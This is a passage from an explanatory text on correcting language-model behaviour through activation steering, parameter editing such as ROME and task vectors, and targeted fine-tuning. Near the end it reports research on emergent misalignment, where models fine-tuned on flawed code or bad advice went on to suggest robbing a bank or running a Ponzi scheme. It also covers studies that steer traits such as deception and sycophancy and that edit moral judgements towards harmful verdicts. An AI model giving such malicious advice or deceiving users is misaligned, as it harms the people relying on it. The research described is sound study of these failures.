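Contrasting examples can fail to steer an agent if they differ only after it has made its choice. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) trained small networks to reach a goal by either of two routes, then tried to steer them toward the upper one. Without steering, the networks took the upper route 43% of the time. With a vector built from successful runs along each route, they took it 41% of the time, and with two more elaborate methods based on contrasting runs, 45% and 49%.

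At the fork, the network receives the same input whichever route it then takes. Its activations are therefore the same in both kinds of run, and subtracting them gives zero. The runs differ only at later squares, so the vector encodes being on the upper route and has little to do with choosing it. Similarly, a vector built from recordings of gentle and rough deliveries might encode the sight of broken glass and do nothing to make the robot bend down.

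The researchers' alternative gives each action credit for what followed it:

*v* = average of [(*G* − *b*) × ∇ₕ log π(*a* | *s*)].

Here *G* is the total score from that moment on, *b* is a typical score, and the gradient ∇ₕ log π(*a* | *s*) is the direction of change in the activations that would most increase the probability of the action taken. Actions that led to better scores than usual move the vector along their gradients, and the rest move it in the opposite direction. At the fork, the activations are the same whether the agent goes up or down, but the gradients differ, so the vector can separate the two actions. The vector raised the use of the upper route to 82%, close to the 86% from fine-tuning, and the average path grew only from 4.36 steps to 4.54.

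Mini and colleagues had avoided the problem by contrasting two situations, with and without cheese, instead of two outcomes. Researchers who steer language models often do something similar by giving the model opposite instructions, so that its activations differ before it writes the first word.

### Which behaviours move in language models

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tried to induce 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, by steering and by prompting. Another language model scored how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. For personality traits such as extraversion, steering averaged 90.8 and a simple prompt averaged 87.9. For undesirable tendencies such as deception and sycophancy, the averages were 71.3 and 69.4. But steering did much worse than prompting at making the model imitate public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1)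 and types of people such as pirates and vegans (67.1 against 88.7).

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but is poor at supplying the facts and vocabulary that a particular character needs. The distance between the positive and negative examples did not predict which behaviours could be steered successfully (the correlation was −0.045), so engineers have to try a vector to find out whether it works.

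Steering is most useful for correction if it can also weaken a behaviour. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested both strengthening and weakening for ten personality traits. Five of them show the range of results, again scored from 0 to 100.

| Trait | α = −1 | No steering | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
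| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The model already scored near the top of the scale for dependability and calmness, so steering could only lower those scores. Steering barely made it self-interested at any strength, which the researchers attribute to safety training.

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) found the same three patterns in a larger audit of 53 traits in two open-weight models. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it, steerable if it started lower and gained at least 10, and intractable if it started low and stayed low. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 natural and 1 intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 natural and 5 intractable, and the model refused to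 produce the examples needed for the remaining one.

All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful, autonomous and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Steering raised them by only 3.8 points on average in Qwen3-8B and 2.4 in gpt-oss-20b. These small gains are discouraging for anyone hoping to make an agent more careful about its task by adding a vector, though most of these traits had little room to rise. The audit did not systematically test negative steering strengths, so it doesn't show whether steering could make an overly autonomous agent less autonomous.

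A vector that works on multiple-choice questions can also fail when the model writes freely. Raj tested three behaviours in free writing in four models and had another model score the replies from 0 to 4. Sycophancy changed as intended, averaging 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Negative steering lowered the average refusal score from 2.62 to 2.25, but positive steering did not raise it. Hallucination, the invention of facts, rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 with steering in either direction, although the multiple-choice results suggested that steering could reduce it.

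### What stronger steering costs

As α increases, the behaviour usually becomes stronger at first and then weaker as the text becomes incoherent. Bas and Novak found this pattern for most of their behaviours, while coherence and relevance to the question fell steadily from the start. Across all their trials, steering averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, compared with about 88 and 80 for prompting. They tested strengths from 1 to 20, so these averages may include many settings that no one would choose.

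Broken text can look like a successful correction, because a chatbot that only repeats one word no longer flatters the user. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) therefore counts unusable answers before interpreting a fall in sycophancy. For Mistral 7B, at most 20% of answers were unusable at steering strengths between −2.5 and 2.5, but at least 80% were unusable at −6 and from 6 upwards. Other models broke down at different strengths, so engineers have to repeat the check for each model.

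Steering reduces a model's abilities well before its text becomes unreadable. Raj measured these losses for seven behaviours, including corrigibility and sycophancy, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Steering each behaviour up and down in each model gave 56 cases. For each case, Raj chose the steering strength that had the largest effect while keeping the estimated loss within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on all three ability tests. The chosen strength passed if new data confirmed that the behaviour changed and the loss stayed within the limit.

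| Allowed loss | Cases with a usable strength | Survived on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the strictest limit, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour on new data, so most failures came from the ability tests. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because Raj requires the lower end of the confidence interval to stay within the limit and each test had about 1,500 questions or fewer. If steering made 60 right answers wrong and 60 wrong answers right, the true loss could be zero, but the interval would still include a loss of more than one point.

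Staying within the limit on three tests didn't protect other abilities. At the settings Raj chose for a 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.24 points on average. Raj used just 64 of the problems, so only 14 of the 56 cases showed a clear fall individually. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.63% on average and was closely tied to the relative strength of the steering (rank correlation 0.82). Across all the settings Raj selected, steering moved the probability of the chosen answer by only about 12 points in the intended direction.

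The loss of ability also depends on the behaviour being steered. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a method on Llama 3.3 70B. Steering towards compassion largely preserved the model's ability, but steering towards honesty lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by 16 points. The method relies on a boundary between activations that show the trait and activations that don't. Activations from ordinary text fell on the dishonest side of this boundary, so the method steered them heavily even when nothing needed correcting.

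### Combining vectors

A company may want its chatbot to be both franker and more concise. The simplest way is to add a vector for each trait, and this sometimes works well. In the maze, subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects. Feng and colleagues added a vector for outgoingness and subtracted one for compassion, and the model became more extraverted and less agreeable, as intended.

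Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B toward two traits at once, testing all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. In 64 pairs, both traits stayed strong. In 67, one stayed strong while the other lost more than 20 points compared with steering it alone. In the remaining 40, both lost more than 20 points. All 40 were among the 120 pairs in which both traits were steerable. In the other 51 pairs, at least one trait was part of the model's default behaviour, and at least one stayed strong.

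This was a severe test, because the researchers applied both vectors at the same layer and at the highest strength they used. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that simply adding the vectors works reliably for attributes such as language and conciseness if each vector is applied at a layer and strength that suit it.

Vectors can also interfere because they partly point the same way. Suppose the vector for frankness is (1, 0) and the one for brevity is (0.6, 0.8). Adding both gives (1.6, 0.8), which pushes 60% harder towards frankness than the engineers intended. They can prevent this by removing the part of the second vector that lies along the first:

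*v*₂′ = *v*₂ − [(*v*₁ · *v*₂) / (*v*₁ · *v*₁)] *v*₁ = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8).

The two vectors are now orthogonal (at right angles). Ogasawara, Oozeer and Abdullah (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, found that making vectors orthogonal let them steer several traits at once without one inducing another. But orthogonality may not always be enough, since Raj found that the angle between two vectors only weakly predicted how steering one behaviour affected another.

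Compatible vectors can work better together than alone. Poupart and colleagues built three for a chess network, each from 40 puzzles about one tactic, such as attacking two pieces at once. Used alone, each vector multiplied the probability of the right move on puzzles about its tactic by about 1.5 on average. With all three active, the factor was about 2.2. Adding three vectors also changes the activations more than adding one, which may account for part of the improvement.

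### Transferring and removing a vector

A company that has built a vector for one version of a model may be able to reuse it on the next. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) took vectors for traits such as sycophancy and rudeness from early stages in the training of OLMo-3-7B. Vectors from as early as 0.22% of the way through pretraining still steered the finished chat model, even though they pointed in quite different directions from later vectors for the same traits. Their effect weakened mainly during direct preference optimisation, a stage that trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

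A second model, Apertus-8B, was an exception. Vectors for evil behaviour extracted before the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished version. The company should test an old vector again before relying on it. Vectors can also transfer between sibling models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) swapped vectors that improve mathematics between the general, chat and mathematics versions of the same models, and in most cases the vectors kept a meaningful part of their benefit.

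Moving a vector between separately trained models is harder, because they can represent the same idea along different directions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) finds that a vector copied directly between such models can have the opposite effect. To correct for this, researchers can run both models on the same text, calculate the rotation that best matches their activations, and apply it to the vector. *VERS* (2026) used similar fitted maps to move a vector from a 1.7-billion-parameter model to three larger ones, the largest with 235 billion parameters. The vector reduces expressions of doubt in a model's reasoning, and it shortened the larger models' output by 30–35% after the researchers adjusted its strength for each. The larger models already answered almost every test question correctly, so the test could not show whether the vector would impair reasoning on harder questions.

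Setting α to zero removes the vector. The network then computes exactly what it did before, because *h*′ equals *h* and the parameters never changed. If the chatbot's vector has an unwanted effect, such as making it refuse fewer harmful requests, the company can switch it off at once. The chatbot's earlier replies remain in any ongoing conversation and may still influence later replies, so fully restoring the old behaviour requires a new conversation.

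The correction is just as easy to lose. It exists only in the software that runs the model, so a copy of the parameters behaves as the model did before steering. *VSPO* (2026) addresses this by applying steering during training, so that the change lasts without the steering vector.

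## Editing the agent's parameters

A change to the chatbot's parameters carries over to every copy of the model, unlike a steering vector. Engineers can edit one layer to replace a single response, or they can add, subtract or average the parameters of models they have already fine-tuned.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

Locate-then-edit methods find where a network recalls a fact and then change the parameters there. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known one, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To find where to edit, they gave the language model GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the activations for the subject's name, which made the right answer, "Seattle", less likely. They then restored one activation at a time to see which ones made "Seattle" more likely again.

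Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the layer's feed-forward module, which processes each token separately, and little came from attention, which moves information between tokens.

A feed-forward module computes a list of numbers *k* from each token and multiplies it by a matrix *W*. Meng and colleagues treat *W* as a memory, in which the key *k* identifies the subject and the value *Wk* carries what the model knows about it. Changing a fact then means finding a new matrix *Ŵ* that returns a new value *v*\* for the subject's key *k*\*. Many matrices would do this. ROME uses the one that changes the values of other keys least, measured by the sum of squared changes:

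*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*) · *k*\*).

The matrix *C*, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia, records which keys are common in ordinary text. The difference *v*\* − *Wk*\* is the gap between the value the engineers want the layer to return and the value it returns now. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix of rank one, which is where the method gets its name.

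ROME computes *k*\* by averaging the subject's key over 50 short random openings, so that the edit doesn't depend on the words before the subject. It finds *v*\* by searching for a layer output that makes the new answer likely without changing how the model completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is a".

### An edit small enough to do by hand

An example with two-number keys can show where side effects come from, although real keys contain thousands of numbers. Suppose the company wants to change the information its chatbot stores about the Leeds depot, whose key is (1, 0). The Leeds office has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the Paris office has (0, 1). Let *W* and *C* both be the identity matrix, so the layer returns every key unchanged and no direction is more common than another.

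If the new value for the depot is (0, 1), then Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Multiplying this column by the row (1, 0) and adding the result to *W* gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Subject | Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds depot | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Leeds office | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |
| Paris office | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

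The edit gives the depot its new value and leaves Paris unchanged, but it also changes the Leeds office. The value for any key *k* changes by Λ multiplied by (*C*⁻¹*k*\*) · *k*, and in this example that dot product is the overlap between *k* and the depot's key. The office's key has an overlap of 0.6, so the office receives 60% of the edit.

The matrix *C* can protect the office's value if the office appears often in the text sample. Suppose the Leeds office appears nine times and the other two subjects once each. The same edit then changes the office's value only slightly, to about (0.51, 0.89), but shifts most of the damage to a rarer key, moving Paris from (0, 1) to about (0.64, 0.36). A real layer has far more directions available, but it also stores far more than three subjects.

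### How well ROME changes facts

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements, because a model might already have partly learned a true one. They made 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, such as changing Pierre Curie's area of work to medicine (he was a physicist). An edit succeeded if the new answer became more probable than the old one. For similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, the old answer had to stay more probable.

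| | Edited prompt | Reworded prompt | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Models edited by fine-tuning gave the new answer, but often gave it for similar subjects too. ROME mostly avoided this. However, the test for similar subjects is lenient, because a model passes if it ranks "physics" above "medicine" for another physicist, even if its top answer has changed to "chemistry".

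After the edit, GPT-2 XL also wrote that Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine. These fabricated details fit the new fact, which shows that the edit did more than insert a word, but the edit did not specify them. Edits also work in only one direction. Changing what the model writes after "The Space Needle is" does not change what it writes after "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". Meng and colleagues present ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, and they did not investigate other kinds of learned belief.

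### Adding and subtracting fine-tuned models

ROME needs a subject and an answer. A general tendency such as rudeness has neither, but a developer can fine-tune a model to be rude and see how the parameters change. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call this change a task vector. If θ_pre lists the parameters before fine-tuning and θ_ft lists them afterwards, then

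τ = θ_ft − θ_pre and θ_new = θ_pre + λτ.

Setting λ to 1 gives the fine-tuned model. A negative λ moves the parameters the opposite way, which should make the model less rude than it was originally. Engineers choose λ on separate data, as they do the strength of steering.

To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, the researchers fine-tuned it on highly toxic online comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model's weights. They scored 1,000 outputs from each version for toxicity and measured each version's perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better).

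| Version | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

The last version stopped being toxic only because it could no longer write. A random vector of the same size changed neither measure, so the improvement came from the direction of the task vector. But perplexity is a narrow test of competence, and the subtraction may also have weakened the model's ability to write in the style and on the subjects that the toxic comments shared. Engineers might be able to limit this damage by first subtracting a vector for polite comments from the vector for toxic ones, to cancel what the two have in common.

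Later researchers have used subtraction against untruthfulness, social bias and hallucination as well, according to *Task Vector Bases* (2025).

Adding task vectors combines skills. In image recognition, a model with two vectors added kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialist models, and one with eight kept 91.2%. Most pairs of vectors were close to orthogonal, and the main exceptions came from similar tasks, such as reading handwritten digits and reading house numbers. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this near-orthogonality as critical to addition, and warns that combined vectors can still interact in ways that addition doesn't predict.

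Parameter arithmetic is safer when fine-tuning has moved the parameters only a little. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two parameters, *a* and *b*, which both start at 1. One fine-tuned copy raises *a* to 3 and another raises *b* to 3, so each copy triples the input. Adding both changes to the original gives a network that multiplies its input by 3 × 3 = 9, and averaging the two copies gives one that multiplies it by 2 × 2 = 4. If fine-tuning had raised each parameter only to 1.1, adding both changes would give 1.21, close to the 1.2 expected from adding the two separate effects.

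*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proves that subtraction can remove one task while keeping another if the two are unrelated or contradictory. The proof covers simple classification tasks that each depend on one distinguishing pattern. An unwanted objective may be less separate from related skills. A vector for flattering replies probably also contains politeness, which the company would want to keep.

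Averaging can also set a trade-off between objectives. *Rewarded soups* (2023) fine-tunes copies of one model on different rewards and then averages their parameters:

θ = *w*₁θ₁ + *w*₂θ₂ + …, with weights that add up to 1.

In its experiments, changing the weights was an efficient way to produce Pareto-optimal models, meaning that no other available model did better on one reward without doing worse on another. The courier company could combine its accurate chatbot and its brief one this way, provided both came from the same original model. Unlike a mixture of their probabilities, the averaged model would take no more computation to run than either chatbot alone. However, no formula guarantees that the averaged model is the best policy for the weighted rewards, whereas one does for combining probabilities when the specialists are ideal.

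### From facts to values

An engineer could write a moral judgement in the form that ROME requires, with an action as the subject and a verdict as the answer. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* with 1,001 moral scenarios, such as one where a student can either share credit for a group project or exaggerate their own part. Some edits changed what the model would do in a scenario, and others changed its verdict on an action. ROME and light fine-tuning were both highly effective at making these edits in open-weight models, towards either good or bad behaviour.

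The researchers then made a single edit and tested the model on other scenarios. Its moral accuracy, the share of answers that matched the benchmark's labels, changed across several datasets and levels of difficulty. Judgements about justice and virtue changed most easily, while those about duties were harder to change. Putting the new behaviour in the prompt generally had less effect than changing the parameters.

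Editing hardly changed Llama 3 8B's general ability, as measured by tests of answering yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), answering factual questions (NaturalQuestions), solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (NLI). The scores after editing are averages over five edits with ROME.

| Test | Before | After a harmful edit | After a benevolent edit |
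|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 62.20% | 61.76% | 61.00% |
| NaturalQuestions | 33.00% | 33.52% | 33.12% |
| GSM8K | 99.60% | 99.56% | 99.44% |
| NLI | 85.20% | 84.56% | 84.48% |

The GSM8K score is surprisingly high for a model of this size, so it should count for less than the others. A developer who checked only these four tests would have missed the change in moral behaviour. The edits had good efficacy and retention but poor locality.

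A model's moral accuracy can change without its values changing. An edit that merely made one verdict more likely everywhere could look like a broad moral decline, because the researchers balanced the labels in their datasets and a model that answered "wrong" to everything would score about 50% on a two-way question. To distinguish this bias from a change in values, engineers would have to check whether the errors all lean towards the verdict they inserted.

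*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) tests whether a moral edit survives rewording. Its benchmark has more than 1,200 edits drawn from four ethical theories. One edit makes the model complete "Cheating on an exam illustrates" with "creativity" where it might have written "dishonesty". Such edits are deliberately perverse because an unedited model might already give a sensible target answer. The experiments date from 2024 and mainly used GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, so the results may not hold for current models.

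| | ROME | Fine-tuning one layer | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Reworded verb ("shows" for "illustrates") | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| Reworded action ("bending the rules in a test") | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.86 |

These are average success rates for 1,200 specific actions, where 1 is perfect. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training only an adapter. ROME always changed the answer to the original prompt but usually failed when the action was described differently, probably because it attaches the new answer to the key for one phrase. It did better in a smaller test on Llama 2 7B, where it scored 0.47 on reworded actions. That still falls short of a person's change of mind about cheating, which would hold however the cheating was described.

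Ripa and Davies also measured locality by how much the probability of the old verdict changed for related actions, such as insider trading after an edit about stealing. For ROME the average change was only 0.0004. They acknowledge that this test is limited. Their first measure gave every method the same score, and the second can barely detect damage if the model rarely gave the old verdict's exact word before the edit. In two of the four ethical theories, the old and new verdicts started with almost equal probabilities, which suggests that both were often improbable.

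The two studies seem to disagree, since single edits spread widely in one and did not carry over to a paraphrase in the other. They used different models and tests, so both results could be right. An edit attached to a phrase might miss other descriptions of the same act but still affect unrelated scenarios that share its question format or have similar keys. If so, which scenarios an edit affects depends on how the network represents the words, which may not match the moral category the engineers had in mind.

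### Predicting where an edit will spread

Editing one fact in a model should also change some related facts. If an athlete moves to another team, the model should update the facts that depend on the team, but not the athlete's nationality. Researchers call both the wanted and the unwanted changes to other facts ripple effects.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Across five editing methods, an average of 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed did change. But the model also stopped giving the right answer for 64.7% of the nearby facts that it had answered correctly before the edit and that should have stayed the same. This test is harder than the one Meng and colleagues used for similar subjects, because the model must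 still give the right answer, not just rate it as more likely than the inserted one. Damage was more common when the protected facts had keys close to the edited fact's key, as with the Leeds office, and when they were densely clustered.

Unwanted ripples can also reach facts with no obvious connection. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, predict them before editing by comparing the model's activations for two facts. They take the activations *h* at the last of the layers that matter most for recalling facts, and calculate

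overlap = (*h*₁ · *h*₂) / (‖*h*₁‖ ‖*h*₂‖).

The overlap is 1 if the two sets of activations point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal. The keys for the Leeds depot and the Leeds office have an overlap of 0.6. The calculation needs only one partial run of the model per fact, so the researchers could compare 11,427 facts with each other. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship had an overlap of more than 0.7 with 1,257 other facts. In one cluster of 1,149 facts, 87.9% of the links joined facts about different subjects, so a check limited to the edited subject would have missed most of the links.

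The researchers then edited three models with five methods and measured how much the output changed for facts they had not edited. The rank correlation between overlap and this change was between 0.80 and 0.92, compared with 0.39 to 0.69 for a rival method based on gradients. The correlation may be lower in practice, because the researchers chose 1,000 pairs of facts that covered a wide range of changes, and correlations tend to be weaker when most changes are small. Their layer-by-layer analysis also gives lower figures for Llama 3, between 0.62 and 0.71. They note that a correlation doesn't establish that the overlap causes the damage, but engineers can still use the overlap to decide which answers to check after an edit.

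A separate problem is that an edit may not spread to the facts that follow from it. After an edit that changes the US president, a model may still name the previous president's wife as first lady. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) works out such consequences in advance. It extracts rules from a database, such as that the first lady is the president's spouse, and keeps those that the language model also accepts. It then applies the rules to each edit and inserts the derived facts along with the original one. With MEMIT, a successor to ROME that makes many edits at once, this raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on logical consequences from 18.6% to 58.7%. The success rate of the original edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, but a version of MEMIT that better handles several edits to one subject brought it back to 98.2%.

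Even edits to family relationships don't always have a single consequence. If an edit makes two people siblings, either one's father could become the other's, and the rule doesn't determine which. The consequences of editing a moral judgement would be even harder to work out. If the company edits its chatbot to treat leaving parcels in the rain as careless, no database lists whether leaving them beside a sprinkler is careless too.

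Huang, Liu and colleagues plan the wanted changes and the protected facts together. For each fact *i* that should change, their method chooses a new value *vᵢ* by minimising

Σ −log P(new answer *i*) + α Σ (1 + *dᵢ*) ‖*vᵢ* − *Wkᵢ*‖² + β Σ *sᵢⱼ* ‖*vᵢ* − *vⱼ*‖².

The first sum makes the new answers likely. The second limits how far each value moves, more tightly when *dᵢ* is high, which means the fact's key is close to a protected one. The third keeps the new values of two facts similar if their keys are close, since a single matrix can't easily return very different values for nearly identical keys. If the planned values don't produce the right answers, the method doesn't make the edit.

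In Llama 3 8B, the method scored 63.8% on one measure of preserved facts, compared with 49.7% for the best earlier method tested. Removing the second sum lowered the score to 44.6%, and removing the third mainly reduced the spread of edits to related facts. The edits themselves succeeded slightly less often, at 96.2% compared with 99.2% for the best alternative, partly because the method rejected 3.7% of requests.

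### When edits accumulate

A company that keeps finding faults will want to make many edits, and each can disturb the ones before it. Suppose the engineers notice that the edit to the Leeds depot has corrupted the output for the Leeds office, and they use the same formula to restore that output to (0.6, 0.8). The new matrix has rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.64, 0.52). The office's output is correct again, but the depot now returns (0.36, 0.64) instead of (0, 1), so the repair has undone over a third of the original correction. Paris, which the first edit didn't change, now returns (0.48, 0.52).

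*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) compares several methods after 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. It again measures locality on unrelated prompts, and it measures ability as the average score on five general tests.

| Method | Edits that worked | Reworded prompts | Locality | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.9% | 1.2% | 100% | 62.1% |
| ROME | 15.4% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3% | 59.4% | 15.8% | 25.5% |
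| LocFT-BF | 99.8% | 55.8% | 1.9% | 41.9% |
| KLOD | 99.7% | 47.4% | 44.8% | 60.8% |

ROME, which was designed for single edits, nearly destroyed the model. AlphaEdit protects a sample of existing keys by allowing only updates that leave their values unchanged. In the two-dimensional example, it could protect the Leeds office completely, but Paris would then move to (0.75, 0.25). If it had to protect both offices, it could not edit the depot at all. A real layer leaves more room for edits, but only the keys in the sample are guaranteed to keep their values.

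LocFT-BF fine-tunes a single matrix in one layer. Nearly every edit worked, but almost all of the model's predictions on unrelated prompts changed. Jeong and colleagues attribute such damage partly to the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding the model for making the new answer more probable even when it is already clearly the most probable. Training can do this by lowering the probabilities of the alternatives unevenly, and those distortions add up over thousands of edits.

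KLOD also fine-tunes one matrix, but it stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches a set level, 85% in the main tests. It also penalises changes in the relative probabilities of the other answers. Suppose the chatbot gives closing times of six, seven and eight o'clock probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the company wants six. Raising six to 0.85 leaves 0.15 for the others. The penalty favours keeping seven twice as likely as eight, at 0.10 and 0.05, whereas ordinary training might leave eight with nearly all of the 0.15. Another penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions for the words of the prompt.

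KLOD preserved far more of the model's other behaviour, although more than half of its predictions on unrelated prompts still changed. On a second set of edits, written as ordinary questions, locality (the share of unrelated predictions that stayed the same) was 86.5%, compared with 51.2% for LocFT-BF. In Qwen2.5 7B, locality on the first set was only 29.5%. Jeong and colleagues conclude that KLOD reduces the accumulated damage but doesn't eliminate it.

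KLOD also had all 3,000 edits from the start and trained on them together, in shuffled batches over several passes. A company that finds one fault a week can't do this unless it keeps the original model and reapplies the whole set of edits to it each time a fault is found.

Keeping the original is also the safest way to reverse an edit. Engineers can undo an edit exactly by subtracting the matrix they added, but only if they haven't edited the same layer since. In the example, subtracting the depot edit after the repair leaves the Leeds office at (1.2, 0.2) instead of (0.6, 0.8), because the repair still compensates for damage that the subtraction removed.

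## Brief further training on examples of the error

The usual way to correct a language model is targeted fine-tuning, which means briefly training it further on examples of the error. This is the right baseline for judging steering and model editing, since there is little reason to use a less familiar method that works no better.

Suppose the courier company's chatbot still gives in to customers who are wrong about the delivery rules. The engineers collect a few hundred of these conversations and write the reply the chatbot should have given in each. They set some aside for testing, along with conversations on other subjects. Training then makes the written replies more likely by lowering the loss

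*L* = −average of log π(next token | text so far).

The engineers can train every parameter or only an adapter. A LoRA adapter leaves a weight matrix *W* frozen and adds the product of two much smaller matrices to it. If *W* is 4,096 × 4,096, it has about 16.8 million parameters. A rank-32 adapter for it consists of a 4,096 × 32 matrix and a 32 × 4,096 matrix, which together have about 262,000 parameters. If the engineers store the adapter separately, they can remove it and recover the original model exactly.

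### Limiting what else changes

This loss covers only the examples, so nothing in it discourages changes elsewhere. One remedy is to add the KL penalty that reinforcement learning often uses to keep a model close to its reference model:

*L*_total = *L* + λ × (KL divergence of the new model from the original).

The penalty also weakens the correction. Suppose the original chatbot corrects a mistaken customer 10% of the time and otherwise gives in, and treat each reply as a single choice between the two. With λ at 0.1, the total loss is lowest when the chatbot corrects the customer 99.96% of the time. With λ at 1, it is lowest at 48%. The effect is stronger when the original chatbot was very unlikely to give the wanted reply. If it gave that reply one time in a million, the total loss with λ at 0.1 is lowest when the trained chatbot gives it about 69% of the time.

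The other common remedy is to mix ordinary data into the training. OpenAI did this with InstructGPT, an early model that followed instructions, adding text from pretraining to recover performance lost on public language tests (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The courier company could add good replies to questions about opening hours and bills, so that changing those replies would raise the training loss.

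### Emergent misalignment

Training on one narrow kind of bad output can make a model behave badly on other subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They again used 6,000 examples per subject, then asked each model 44 unrelated questions. Training on wrong advice in any of the subjects caused broad misalignment, while training on correct advice did not. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization*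 (2025), a user asks for ten ways to make money quickly. The original model suggests freelance work, but the model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggests robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions and found misalignment once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. They also found that misalignment spread to other subjects without supervised examples, when they used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. OpenAI's goblins had likewise spread from a reward that applied under only one prompt.

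Training on harmless examples can also cause broader misalignment. *Position* (2026) reports that 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88%) were misaligned after training on unusual aesthetic preferences, and 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) after training on scatological preferences. These rates are similar to the 4.01% reported in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) for a small model trained on insecure code.

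However, a single misalignment rate can be misleading. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across 8 models and 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates could show very different mixes of these behaviours, and the usual tests could fail to distinguish misalignment from lost ability. Engineers who correct the chatbot should therefore test for several faults separately, such as deceiving customers or giving dangerous advice.

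### Why the lesson spreads

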